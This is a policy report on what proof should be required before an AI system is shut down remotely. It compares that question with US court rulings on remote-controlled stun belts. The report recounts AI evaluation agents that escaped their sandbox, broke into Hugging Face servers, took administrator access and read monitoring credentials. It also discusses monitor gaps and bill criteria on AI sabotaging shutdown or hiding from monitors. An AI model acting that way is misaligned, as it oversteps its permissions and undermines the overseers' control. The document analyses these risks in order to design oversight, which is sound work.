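# Evidence required before an AI system is shut down remotely: need, reliability, error rates and operator training

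## What a remote shutdown mechanism is and what can be proved about it

A remote shutdown mechanism, or kill switch, is the equipment, software and procedure that let someone at a distance stop or restrict an AI system that is in use. The systems at issue are mostly large models that a company trains once and then runs in data centres for many customers at a time. Running a trained model is called inference. Many of these models now work as agents, which carry out a task over many steps, executing code and using passwords and outside services with little human direction. A person who wants to stop an agent is seldom near the machine it runs on and may not know which machine that is.

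In 2026, remote shutdown became a legal issue as well as an engineering one. In July, two members of the US House of Representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require the largest developers to keep the ability to stop their systems. The bill was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). In California, an expert panel convened by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended giving state officials emergency shutdown powers, as CalMatters reported in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

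A remote shutdown mechanism can do harm if someone uses it by mistake, because a hospital or bank that relies on the model loses access to it. It can also do harm if it fails, and may then be worse than no mechanism, because people will have taken risks in the belief that it would work. People therefore want to know what can be proved about a mechanism before they trust it.

### The July 2026 incident

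Much of the debate refers to an incident at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. In July 2026 the company was testing how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses, with reduced safeguards and in an environment that was supposed to have no open route to the internet. The agents reached the internet on July 8, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and reported no evidence of tampering with the public models it hosts. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company noticed unusual activity in its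 own network on July 19, connected it to Hugging Face on July 20 and disclosed its part on July 21. An internal team had already seen an agent using the internet without permission in late May. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the evaluation, and on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. After an outage on July 4 the company took the affected server offline and repaired it, then resumed the evaluations on July 7, a day before the agents reached the internet again.

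The break-in cannot have prompted the drafting of the House bill, because the posted text is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed anything, as Virtualization & Cloud Review pointed out in *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026). It may have hastened the bill's introduction on July 23, and the sponsors cited it afterwards as an example. News reports often treat the break-in as the bill's origin, and Anadolu Agency, the Turkish news agency, called it the immediate catalyst.

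### The parts of the mechanism

A shutdown starts with monitoring, the software or staff that watch the system and raise an alarm. Ordinary security tools watch network traffic and log-ins. Some developers add chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out as it works. OpenAI had such monitors but did not run them on the July evaluations. It has since claimed that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may well be right, but OpenAI had already used its investigation to make the monitor better at catching this sort of behaviour. The claim is therefore weak evidence about the next incident, which may look different.

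A person or a program then decides what to do about the alarm. On June 27 the alarm worked but staff chose to carry on, so even a flawless switch would not have changed the outcome. Under the rule that OpenAI adopted afterwards, staff who receive a severe alert must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company is also building a way to end an evaluation when nobody responds to an alert. According to Digital Trends, it told members of Congress in a September letter that its engineers were developing systems to shut activity down automatically. A program can act in seconds, but it removes the last person who might catch a false alarm, so the alarm has to be more accurate.

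The command path carries the shutdown order to the machines and includes the control console, the network, and the credentials that mark an order as genuine. Orders have to arrive, and nobody without authority should be able to send one. Both are harder to guarantee when the monitored system is good at hacking. Axios reported that the July agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure and could read 956 stored secrets, including sensor credentials for the company's monitoring tool. A drill in which the model stays passive proves little about whether shutdown would work on a model that can interfere with the command path.

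The last component in the path stops the system. It may kill a running process, refuse new requests, or withdraw the keys and passwords without which an agent can do little outside its own machine. MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells a product of the last type called Agent Kill Switch. The company claims that the shutdown order holds even when an agent tries to evade it, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), but a buyer would want to see the tests. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, proposed a more drastic design that builds the stop into hardware, using chips that would run only with valid authorisation. A machine with such a chip would eventually stop if it lost contact, whereas one with an ordinary switch would keep running and could no longer be stopped remotely.

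The last element is the safe state, the condition in which the stopped system, and whatever depends on it, does the least harm. Turning everything off does not always achieve it. The US House of Representatives' draft *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require a company that receives an emergency order to preserve the model's weights (the numbers produced by training that make up the model) and its operating data. Regulators would also consider requiring companies to be able to move dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version.

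Someone must also confirm that the stop is complete, which can be difficult. By July 23 OpenAI had reports that all work involving the family of models behind the incident was shut down. Those reports were wrong, because one more saved version from the same family was still running with little traffic. OpenAI stopped it six days later, on July 29, according to its technical report on the incident.

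### What "stop" can mean

The developer of a widely used model loads copies of its weights onto many machines, often in several data centres and sometimes in a cloud company's buildings. Software distributes incoming requests among these machines. "Stop the model" can therefore mean quite different things.

| Action | What ceases | What goes on |
|---|---|---|
| End one session | One conversation or task | Everything else, including a new session by the same user |
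| Suspend one account | That customer's use | All other customers; the same person under another account |
| Disable one capability | For example, running code | Every other use of the model |
| End all user access | Use by outsiders | The developer's own testing, training and internal use |
| Stop all inference | Every answer and action by the copies the developer controls | Programs that agents have already started elsewhere; copies in other hands |
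| Cut power to a data centre | Everything in the building, unrelated work included | Copies in other buildings |

Ending all user access would not have stopped the agents in July, because they were running in an internal test. Stopping inference would have halted them but not removed what they left behind. In the first hours of July 20, responders at OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 software repositories the agents had used for messages. Other agents can use such leftovers, as happened on July 19, when agents running on a different model found key material from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access.

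Remote shutdown is more limited still when copies of the model are outside the developer's control. According to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an Arabic-language account of the proposal, the California report acknowledges that it is difficult to disable a model already running on independent outside servers, and it treats complete shutdown as a last resort.

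The House draft requires a developer to maintain the ability to stop inference, end user access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and "shut down" the technology, but its definitions do not cover "shut down". Until a regulator settles whether the term includes halting training or searching for stray copies, a developer cannot show that it can shut the technology down.

### Who holds the switch

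The developer's own shutdown mechanism has the widest reach, because the developer controls the weights and most of the machines. OpenAI is building tools that would let responders halt evaluations across the company, selecting them by type of work, type of agent or task. It has also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

A customer's switch stops only that customer's use of the model. MuleSoft's product lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account. In TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot argued that this narrower control is the one worth having. Large organisations run thousands of connected models and services, he wrote, and shutting them all down to stop one misbehaving agent would do more damage than the agent. This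 argument is sound for a business with one faulty agent, but it is weaker when the model itself is dangerous, because a customer who withdraws an agent's passwords leaves the same model running for everyone else.

The third arrangement is a government order, for which the term "kill switch" is most misleading. Under the House bill, officials would issue an order, the company would carry it out and confirm this, and officials would then check by audit or inspection. Officials would have no button to press and no access to the developer's servers. Under California's plan, the developer would be responsible first, and the state would step in if the developer could not or would not act. The British government rejected a proposed kill-switch amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, arguing that blocking models at home would not stop people building or misusing them elsewhere.

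A shutdown order can be carried out only as precisely as the shutdown mechanism allows. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), Small Wars Journal's summary of an essay by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, reports that Anthropic could not verify nationality at that scale, so the order in effect shut the models down worldwide. Rozenshtein objected that no coherent legal framework governed when the government could use such a power, or by what standard.

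### Approval, activation and the two basic errors

A remote shutdown mechanism needs evidence at approval, when a company, a customer or a regulator accepts it for service, and again at activation, when someone decides whether to use it on a particular occasion. Before approval, engineers have time to test the mechanism repeatedly, including under heavy load, with parts disconnected and against a model that resists, and to record the results. At activation, the evidence concerns one system on one day, and the person deciding may have only minutes. Even a perfect test record gives no reason to shut a system down that day, so the decision needs its own evidence. The testing still has to come first, because an untested mechanism may fail in a real emergency.

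The Californian recommendations would require developers of large systems to demonstrate that they can shut their models down, with periodic tests by independent experts. They would also let the state order a shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. The House draft requires companies to maintain a shutdown capability, but the only audit it provides for comes after an emergency order, to check that the company complied. The department's rules could add an earlier test.

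The mechanism can fail in two ways. In a failure on demand, someone gives the command and the system does not stop. In a false stop, the system stops without good reason, because of a faulty device, an unauthorised command or a mistaken alarm. The decision of June 27 was neither, since nobody gave a command. The saved version that OpenAI found on July 29 comes close to a partial failure on demand. The June order to Anthropic did not cover American users, so for them it worked as a false stop, whatever its merits.

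Precautions against failing to stop a system tend to increase false stops, and vice versa. Suppose a company installs two stopping channels, each of which fails on 1 demand in 100 and causes a false stop once in 100 months. If either channel can stop the system alone, both fail together on only 1 demand in 10,000, but false stops are about twice as frequent as with one channel. If both channels must trigger to stop the system, false stops become rare, but failures on demand rise to about 1 in 50. These figures are invented and assume that the channels fail independently. An agent with administrator access might disable both at once, in which case the 1 in 10,000 figure would no longer hold.

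### Burden and standard of proof

In law, the burden of proof determines who must produce the evidence and who loses if it is missing. The standard of proof is how strong that evidence must be. Reasonable grounds for suspicion may be enough for an arrest. A claimant in an ordinary civil case must show that the claim is more likely true than not, and a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

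In an emergency, the burden of proof often decides the outcome because people lack evidence. If the burden lies on whoever wants to stop the system, the system keeps running when nobody can explain a severe alarm after half an hour. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, the same alarm leads to a pause, because the burden lies on whoever wants to continue. The rule also sets a high standard for continuing, since staff must "conclusively determine", in the technical report's wording, that the alarm is false.

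Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complained that lawmakers had left unclear who would trigger a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. Anyone who approves or uses a mechanism has to answer a somewhat longer list:

1. Need: does this system, on this occasion, present a danger that calls for a stop? Californian courts demand a comparable showing about the individual before a defendant wears a remote-controlled stun belt at trial.
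2. Strength of evidence: who must show the danger, and how convincingly?
3. Reliability: how often will the mechanism fail on demand or stop the system falsely, and which tests support the figures?
4. Alarm accuracy: what share of alarms are mistaken, and how many dangerous events pass without one?
5. Harm from stopping: who depends on the system, and would a smaller step be enough?
6. Operator competence: have the people at the switch trained for the task, and do they have the authority to act?
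7. Later review: what records remain, who can challenge the decision, and who may restart the system?

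## What courts require before a defendant is made to wear a remote-controlled restraint

Since the 1990s, American judges have had to decide when officers may fit a defendant with a stun belt, which disables the wearer with an electric shock sent by remote control. In these cases, judges have considered several of the questions that also arise when an AI system can be shut down remotely. Their rulings protect people on trial, so they apply to AI systems only by analogy.

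### How the belt works

The courtroom model of the stun belt is an elastic band, about four inches wide, that fastens around the waist under the clothes. Two nine-volt batteries power a pair of metal contacts over the left kidney, and a security officer in the courtroom holds the transmitter. In *People v. Mar*, Chief Justice Ronald George (2002) wrote that when the officer presses the button, the belt delivers a 50,000-volt shock for about eight seconds. The wearer generally falls to the ground, shaking uncontrollably, and has weak muscles for the next 30 to 45 minutes. Some wearers may lose control of their bladder and bowels, or suffer seizures or an irregular heartbeat. Once the shock starts, the officer cannot shorten it or lower the voltage.

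Very few people who wear a stun belt receive a shock. The belt controls them through fear of one, an effect that the manufacturer, Stun Tech, reportedly advertised to police and prisons as "total psychological supremacy" over troublesome prisoners. Much of the case law therefore concerns the harm of wearing a belt that nobody activates.

### The manifest-need rule

California's rule on stun belts began with a case about ordinary shackles, *People v. Duran* (Chief Justice Wright, 1976). Bernardo Duran, a prison inmate charged with stabbing another inmate, asked to appear before the jury without wrist and ankle restraints. The trial judge refused without giving reasons, though he let Duran have one hand free to take notes. Duran testified in wrist and ankle shackles, and the California Supreme Court overturned his conviction partly because of them.

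Wright held that a judge may not restrain a defendant in front of the jury without a showing of "manifest need". Shackles may lead jurors to think the defendant is violent. They also affront his dignity and the court's, and may discourage him from testifying. Wright's court had required "evident necessity" as early as 1871, drawing on English common law.

The showing has to consist of facts about the individual defendant. In one earlier case Wright listed as an example, the defendant had threatened to kill witnesses and hidden a lead pipe in the courtroom. In another, the defendant had written letters about getting a weapon and escaping with friends' help. Duran's previous robbery conviction and the violent charge against him were not enough by themselves. Nor could a judge adopt a general policy of shackling inmates on trial.

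These facts must also appear in the trial record, where an appeal court can check them. Otherwise the restraint counts as an abuse of discretion, meaning a decision outside the range the law leaves to a judge. George recounted two later decisions that applied this rule strictly. In a 1991 case, a bailiff had passed on jail rumours of an escape attempt, and the trial judge ordered leg shackles, remarking that it was "better to be safe than sorry". The state's Supreme Court found no manifest need, because nobody had produced evidence of violence or a threat of it. In 1998 the court ruled against a judge who had left the decision to the sheriff's department.

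Some Californian appeal courts had made defendants prove that there was no basis whatever for the shackles. Wright rejected that approach, so the default is now no restraint. "Manifest" suggests a high standard, but he did not say how likely violence or escape has to be, either as a probability or by a familiar legal standard such as more likely than not.

### A hidden device: People v. Mar

In 1996 James Mar was in a police holding cage in Taft, under arrest for a parole violation, when he began shouting and challenging the officers to fight. In the scuffle that followed, a sergeant broke a finger punching him, and prosecutors charged Mar with resisting the officers. The two sides disagreed about who had started the violence, so the jury had to decide whom to believe.

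Mar sat through the first day of testimony without restraints and without incident, although both officers gave evidence against him. Before he testified, security staff put a stun belt on him. His lawyer told the judge that the belt made Mar very nervous and that he was afraid somebody would push the button. The judge mentioned an incident in the courthouse about a month earlier, but admitted knowing only that something had happened. His main argument was that the belt would help Mar keep his temper and so make a better impression on the jury. Mar testified in the belt, which nobody activated. The jury convicted him, and because of his earlier felonies he received a sentence of 26 years to life.

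In 1997 a Californian appeal court held that the manifest-need rule did not cover stun belts, because the jury cannot see the belt and the wearer can move freely. A judge therefore needed only "good cause" to order one. George disagreed, because the rule had never depended on the jury's reaction alone. The court had already warned in 1871 that restraints confuse defendants and hamper their defence. A hidden belt can do the same, since someone who fears a shock may find it hard to follow the evidence or to appear at ease while testifying.

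The belt order failed under this rule. Nobody had told the trial judge, on the record, what Mar had done to justify a belt, and the judge had not found that he was a danger in the courtroom. Wanting to help Mar control himself was no substitute for that finding. George also concluded that the belt might well have affected the verdict, because so much depended on the jury's impression of Mar. The court overturned the conviction six to one.

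Mar may have been dangerous. A lower appeal court had found ample justification for the belt in his earlier convictions for escape and for assaulting an officer, and in his recent threats against prison staff and his own lawyer. George accepted that such facts might well have been enough if someone had established them on the record and the trial judge had relied on them. The state lost because nobody had done so at the time. If the same principle applied to an AI shutdown, whoever gave the order would have to defend it with the evidence it was based on, not whatever investigators found later.

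George told trial judges that, even for a defendant who plainly needs some restraint, they should consider a belt's psychological effect before approving it. They should give considerable weight to the defendant's own view of whether a belt or chains would hamper him more. They should also consider the risk of accidental activation, and a defendant asked to choose between restraints should know about that risk. Someone must first review the defendant's medical history. The Federal Bureau of Prisons did not use the belts on pregnant women or on people with heart disease, epilepsy, multiple sclerosis or muscular dystrophy. Judges should also ask whether the fixed shock is necessary, or whether a belt with a weaker initial shock and a cut-off switch would be enough.

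The question about the cut-off switch also applies to AI systems. A company choosing a shutdown mechanism can ask whether its operators could start with a smaller step and whether they could quickly reverse a mistake.

### Evidence about the device: United States v. Durham

Four months before the Mar ruling, a federal appeals court considered the case of Jeffery Durham, a much more obviously dangerous defendant. He faced trial in Florida for a series of armed bank robberies. In one jail he had slipped out of his leg irons, climbed a fence topped with razor wire and jumped onto an armed guard. In another he had written to his sister explaining how to send him hacksaw blades. At his trial in 2000 he wore leg shackles and a stun belt.

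Durham's lawyer had asked for a hearing on the belt's error rate, the criteria for triggering it, its medical effects and the training of the deputy with the transmitter. The trial judge instead asked a deputy marshal, who was not under oath, a few questions. The deputy said that the marshals took precautions and knew how the belt worked, and that "there won't be any mistakes".

Judge Wilson (2002), in *United States v. Durham*, found this answer useless as evidence because it left out what the precautions were and what training the deputies had received. Wilson held that a court considering a stun belt will probably need to make findings about how the belt works, including the criteria for triggering it and the possibility of accidental discharge. The court must also decide whether restraining this particular defendant serves an essential state interest, consider less restrictive methods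 and put its reasons on the record. Courts seldom need to inquire into how handcuffs work, because everyone knows. Wilson thought a device as new as the belt almost certainly required an evidentiary hearing, unless the defendant raised no factual questions about it.

The government then had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the belt had not harmed Durham's defence. It could not, and the court vacated his convictions. In a concurring opinion, Judge Tjoflat accepted Durham's description of the belt's effects as true because the government had never disputed it, even though the government probably had better access to the facts.

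Strong evidence that Durham was dangerous did not make up for the missing evidence about the belt. Similarly, proof that an AI system is dangerous would not show that its shutdown mechanism is fit for use. If a developer assured a regulator that its staff knew what they were doing and would make no mistakes, it would be offering the same sort of evidence as the deputy did.

The case went back to the trial judge, who held a five-hour hearing on August 23, 2002, one day after the Mar ruling. This time he had much more evidence. The deputy who trained the district's marshals testified, the judge watched a video of volunteers receiving the shock, and the marshals had checked Durham's medical records. A witness said that a skilled prisoner could pick the lock on leg irons in about seven seconds. Chief Judge Vinson (2002) approved the belt again in *United States v. Durham*. He reasoned that without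 it, he would have had to chain at least one of Durham's arms and place several guards within reach of him. The jury would have noticed these measures, and they would have made it harder for Durham to talk to his lawyer.

Wilson's requirements thus did not amount to a ban. They also did not guarantee an accurate picture of the belt, because a judge's findings depend heavily on what the parties present at the hearing. Vinson reported no evidence that anyone had soiled himself during a shock, although George had just cited a magazine account of a company brochure that presented this possibility as a selling point.

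### How often the belt went off by accident

George gave a count of accidental activations but no rate. The manufacturer's president told a Cleveland newspaper in December 1996 that belts had gone off unintentionally nine times. A company spokeswoman gave the Los Angeles Times the same number in April 1997, and a student article in a law journal repeated it in 1998. The number probably came from the company each time, and the company had an interest in keeping it low. George acknowledged he had found no recent publication with a precise total.

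By then the figure of nine was almost certainly too low. George himself mentioned a trial in Alameda County in July 1998 at which a belt went off by accident and put the defendant in hospital. If that belt was of the same make, the total was at least ten. Yet in August 2002 a spokesman for the manufacturer still gave the total as nine, and said people had worn the belt more than 65,000 times, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stun Belt Use in Court Is Curtailed*. A week later Vinson put the total at 11, in about 63,000 wearings.

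Vinson also recorded that the belt had fired 45 times, including the 11 accidents. He divided the accidents by the number of wearings, which gave an error rate of 0.01746 percent, or about 1 in 5,700. Durham's side instead compared the accidents with the number of activations, which gives about 24 percent. Vinson rejected that comparison and called the error rate so low as "to be of no realistic concern".

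Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. Vinson's figure estimates the chance that a person who puts on the belt will be shocked by accident, which is what a judge wants to know before approving one. Durham's figure is the share of shocks that were accidental. Vinson's rate is still rough, because he gave no figure for hours of use, and a wearing might last for a short hearing or a full day of trial. The supplier of a shutdown mechanism could likewise make the same accident record look excellent or poor by choosing what to divide the number of accidents by.

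Seven of the 11 accidents happened before the transmitter had a plastic guard over its button. Vinson concluded that the guard greatly reduced the risk. He is probably right, since a guard should prevent accidental presses and he had evidence of only one electrical fault. However, he did not report how many of the 63,000 wearings came after the guard was added, so nobody can calculate the accident rate with the guard from the four accidents that followed.

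### Wearing, activating and obedience

A judge who approves a belt does not decide when to fire it. An officer makes that decision, perhaps within seconds, which is why the trigger criteria matter so much. The marshals' policy in Durham's case gave five grounds for a shock:

- tampering with the belt
- failing to comply with verbal orders
- trying to escape
- any action that indicates an attempt to injure someone
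- deliberately trying to stay out of the deputy's sight

Failing to comply with verbal orders is a much wider ground than the others. A defendant who keeps talking after the judge tells him to be quiet is disobeying a verbal order, though he endangers nobody. Vinson was satisfied because the evidence indicated that deputies would use the belt only for flagrant misconduct, and would first warn the defendant aloud or with an electronic tone unless he acted too quickly. That safeguard depends on the deputies' self-restraint, since the policy's wording would allow much wider use.

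Justice Goodwin Liu recalled in *People v. Jackson* that a Californian trial judge once ordered an officer to shock a defendant for interrupting her. In the resulting lawsuit, *Hawkins v. Comparet-Cassani*, a lower court temporarily banned all use of stun belts on prisoners in Los Angeles County courtrooms. The case reached the federal appeal court for the Ninth Circuit in 2001. According to George's summary, the Ninth Circuit held that the evidence justified banning the belts for defendants who threatened only verbal disruption, but that the order was too broad because it also stopped officers from using belts against violence or escape.

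George considered this consistent with his own view that a judge may not use a belt to deter outbursts that might damage the defendant's own case. But California law does not limit restraints to violent defendants. Wright had allowed them for someone who plans to disrupt a trial nonviolently. A judge may therefore have grounds to order some form of restraint for a defendant who refuses to be quiet, even if an officer has no grounds to give that defendant a 50,000-volt shock. Trigger criteria for an AI system would likewise be too broad if every disobeyed instruction counted as a danger.

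The difference between wearing the belt and activating it also limits the analogy with AI. The belt does harm even while idle, so judges require a manifest need before a defendant is made to wear it. An idle shutdown mechanism does not harm the hospital or bank that uses the model, although it may give an intruder one more thing to attack. Proof of a specific danger should therefore be required mainly before activation. For the same reason, Wright's objection to shackling every inmate does not count against requiring every large developer to install a shutdown mechanism. Wilson wanted findings on accidental discharge and training. Those findings concern the device and its operators, so the equivalent evidence about a shutdown mechanism should be required when the mechanism is approved. A trial judge considers all of this at one hearing, usually with time to take evidence, but an AI emergency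 may leave no time for a hearing.

### Indiana's ban

Indiana's Supreme Court went further and barred the belts from future use in the state's courtrooms. Matthew Wrinkles, sentenced to death for murdering his wife and two of her relatives, argued that his lawyers should have objected to his stun belt, which he said at least seven jurors had noticed. In *Matthew Eric Wrinkles v. State of Indiana* (Rucker, 2001), the court rejected his appeal but concluded that other restraints "can do the job" without the anguish of wearing the belt or the pain of a shock (quoted in George, 2002).

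*Wrinkles v. State*, a later Indiana Supreme Court opinion in the same litigation, described the ban as applying only to future cases, so it did not help people who had already been tried. The court repeated the rule when another prisoner, Stephenson, complained that he had worn a belt in front of his jury, but the state's courts upheld his conviction and death sentence. A federal appeals court eventually vacated the death sentence because at least four jurors had known about the belt, according to Criminal Legal News' *Seventh Circuit Vacates Death Sentence*.

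Under a complete ban, judges don't have to estimate an accident rate or assess a deputy's training. But a ban makes sense only if other restraints are good enough for every defendant. Durham's case casts doubt on that assumption, because he had escaped from leg irons while a guard was watching him.

### The case for trusting the trial judge

Other judges thought these rules interfered too much with the trial judge, who is responsible for safety in the courtroom. Justice Clark, who dissented from Wright's 1976 decision, argued that the trial judge is best placed to assess the danger, and that appeal courts should presume the judge acted properly unless the defendant shows there was no basis at all for the restraint. He thought Duran's criminal record and the charges against him amply demonstrated the danger, and that the number of inmates due to testify made the courtroom even harder to secure.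 He also pointed out that the majority had no evidence that shackles prejudice jurors, who might equally feel sorry for a defendant in chains.

Justice Janice Rogers Brown, the only dissenter in the Mar case, thought the trial judge had been tactful. Mar's own lawyer had earlier called his behaviour "explosive", and the judge had not recited Mar's history of violence, to avoid provoking him. Brown agreed that the judge should have put his concerns fully on the record, but she would have upheld the conviction. The prosecutor told the Los Angeles Times that the ruling was close to an outright ban.

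Brown also criticised George for his sources on the belt, which included newspaper reports, a magazine article and a law student's paper. Nobody had tested any of them at trial, and she accused the majority of "an embarrassing Google.com search". Her criticism had merit, because George told trial judges to rely on facts in the record but took his own accident count from the press. But he used the count only to advise judges in later cases, and would have overturned Mar's conviction without it.

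Even under these rules, trial judges have a good deal of freedom. An appeal court will overturn a decision to restrain someone only for an abuse of discretion, and under Wright, armed guards needed no special justification unless their numbers were unreasonable. Appeal courts have also upheld some convictions where the order for a belt had little or no support in the record.

In the 2014 Jackson case, the state conceded that the trial judge had been wrong to make a defendant wear a stun belt throughout his murder trial. California's Supreme Court nevertheless upheld his death sentence because it found the error harmless beyond reasonable doubt. Justice Liu agreed about the guilty verdict but not the sentence, because one jury had already failed to agree on the penalty and a defendant's manner can influence jurors who are deciding whether he should live. He accused the majority of reversing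 the burden of proof by relying on a lack of evidence that the belt had done harm, when the state was supposed to prove that it had done none.

The court divided again in 2022, over three men on death row who had worn stun belts while juries considered their sentences. Five justices upheld the use of the belts but called the issue close, according to At the Lectern's *Death sentences affirmed despite disagreement on stun belt use and Batson* (2022). Justice Leondra Kruger wrote separately that because the trial judge had made no express findings, the majority had to "comb the record" for facts to support an inference of manifest need. She did not think the record supported the order, but she considered the mistake harmless and agreed with the result. Liu dissented because he could not rule out that the belts had done harm.

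The majority's approach has some merit because a judge may have had good reasons without stating them, but an appeal court that finds reasons in the record years later cannot know whether the trial judge had them in mind. Courts in Illinois have tried to address this problem with a new hearing. In *People v. Johnson*, the trial judge had kept a belt on the defendant because of his past convictions for "aggressive types of crimes". The Illinois Appellate Court sent the case back for the trial court to consider retrospectively whether 13 listed factors had justified the belt.

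Defendants are sometimes made to wear a stun belt without any decision by the judge. In a case before the New York Court of Appeals in 2023, court staff had put one on the defendant without the judge's knowledge. He could not rely on that violation directly because he had not raised it before the trial court, but he could still argue that his lawyer had been ineffective.

Appeal courts have most reason to defer to a trial judge on things that only someone in the room can observe, such as a defendant's mood or behaviour. They have much less reason to defer on the belt's reliability, because a trial judge who has never seen the accident figures knows no more about them than an appeal court does. Similarly, the staff on duty during an AI incident may be best placed to assess an alarm, but being there gives them no special knowledge of whether the shutdown mechanism will work.

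### What judges ask for and what they leave out

Together, these decisions from different courts add up to a fairly demanding list of proofs, but no single court has adopted all of them in this form.

| Subject | What judges have required | What they have left open |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Facts about this defendant's conduct, on the record (Wright) | How likely violence or escape must be |
| Who decides | The judge's own finding, not the security staff's opinion (George) | How far an appeal court may infer a finding that the judge never stated |
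| Trigger criteria | Findings on what will lead to a shock (Wilson) | Which criteria are too wide |
| Accidental activation | Findings on how likely it is (Wilson) | The highest acceptable rate, and whether to count by wearing, hour or activation |
| Training | Evidence about the training of the person with the transmitter (Wilson) | What the training must contain and how to test it |
| Harm | A review of medical history and attention to psychological effects (George) | How to weigh fear of a shock against the discomfort of chains |
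| Milder measures | Consideration of less restrictive restraints (George and Wilson) | How much extra risk to accept for a milder restraint |

None of the four opinions by Wright, George, Wilson and Vinson sets a numerical limit on failures. Vinson came closest by calculating an error rate and finding it acceptable, but he did not say what rate would have been too high.

The judges also paid almost no attention to failure on demand, when an officer presses the button and nothing happens. Wright required restraints to be "as effective as necessary", and Vinson insisted on back-up devices to stop Durham escaping. But Vinson's figures count only the belts that fired, not the failed attempts to fire one, so they cannot show how reliable the belt was when someone needed it. Courts can perhaps accept that gap, because deputies can still tackle a defendant whose belt does not work. The operators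 of an AI system may have no such fallback, and they would need evidence on failure on demand that these cases do not provide.

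## Which events should permit a shutdown

In the Durham case, Judge Wilson wanted the trial court to establish what would lead an officer to fire a stun belt, but he did not say which reasons would justify firing it. Legislators and officials have tried to set out the reasons for shutting down an AI system in advance. Their drafts differ on whether an official must wait for damage, may act on a warning sign, or may act on a forecast.

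### What makes a trigger criterion usable

A trigger criterion is a stated fact or condition that permits or requires a shutdown. Someone has to be able to observe it in time to prevent harm. A threshold of $100 million in damage is precise, but accountants may need weeks to estimate a loss. An agent's connection to a forbidden network address can show up in a log within seconds, but it is much weaker evidence of danger. Criteria that give early warning usually have this drawback.

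A criterion should also separate harm from suspicion, because they justify different responses. An unexplained log-in may be a good reason to pause one agent while staff investigate, but it is a poor reason to cut off millions of users. If a law uses the same word for a death and an odd log entry, officials cannot tell which response the legislators intended.

Two competent people who look at the same facts should also reach the same answer. A regulator could test a draft criterion by giving two trained reviewers the same files on past incidents. The results need careful reading. Suppose that each reviewer flags 10 files out of 100 as grounds for a shutdown, and that they agree about 90 of the files. That sounds reassuring, but it means they both flagged only five. At least one of them flagged 15 files, and they disagreed about ten of those. (The figures are invented.)

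One of the marshals' grounds for shocking Durham was failure to comply with verbal orders. This ground worked well on timing because anyone in the courtroom could see the failure as it happened, but it separated harm from suspicion poorly because it covered both a lunge at a witness and a muttered remark.

### Who the AI Kill Switch Act would cover

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would let the US Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

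The US House of Representatives' draft applies to a company that operates a "covered technology", or a system that incorporates one, and offers that technology to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar. The company and its affiliates must together have taken in at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year. A covered technology is an AI system whose development used computing power that would cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

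These tests are easy to apply, but they measure size rather than danger. A start-up that spends $150 million on computing and releases its first model in March has no revenue from the year before, so it would fall outside the law until at least the following January, whatever its model could do. If cloud computing became cheaper, a developer could also build an equally capable system without reaching the $100 million cost threshold.

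The definition extends beyond developers to any company that builds another firm's model into its own product and sells access to it, if the company earns enough. The Secretary would have to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year thereafter, taking into account the burden on small businesses, the technology's national-security capabilities and how developers release their weights. The figures in the draft may therefore soon change.

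The bill was still in committee in late November. It will lapse if both chambers don't pass it before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it unless Congress moves unusually fast.

### What counts as a covered incident

The Secretary could issue an order only after a "covered incident". The draft lists four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down a covered technology
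- conduct of the technology that a developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- the technology's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario"

Interference with a shutdown is probably the best of these criteria. If an operator sends a valid order and an agent deletes it, the records should show both events, and reviewers are unlikely to disagree about what happened. The draft does not specify who must interfere, so an engineer who deliberately disconnected the shutdown mechanism would also cause a covered incident, even though the AI system had done nothing wrong. That seems reasonable, because in either case the company can no longer rely on the mechanism.

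The damage criterion is the most clearly tied to harm, but damage takes the longest to observe. The criterion's wording is also ambiguous. "Unintended by a developer or operator" could mean that at least one of them did not intend the damage, or that neither did. Suppose a criminal uses a model through a company's service to attack a power grid. The developer did not intend the attack, but the criminal did, and he might count as the operator, a word the draft does not define. If he does, the criterion covers the attack under the first reading but not the second.

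Concealment is harder to judge. A hidden action usually leaves traces, such as a file the agent changed and then changed back, but reviewers would have to infer a hidden intention from the model's behaviour or its written reasoning, and they could easily disagree. The draft sets no minimum harm for this kind of incident.

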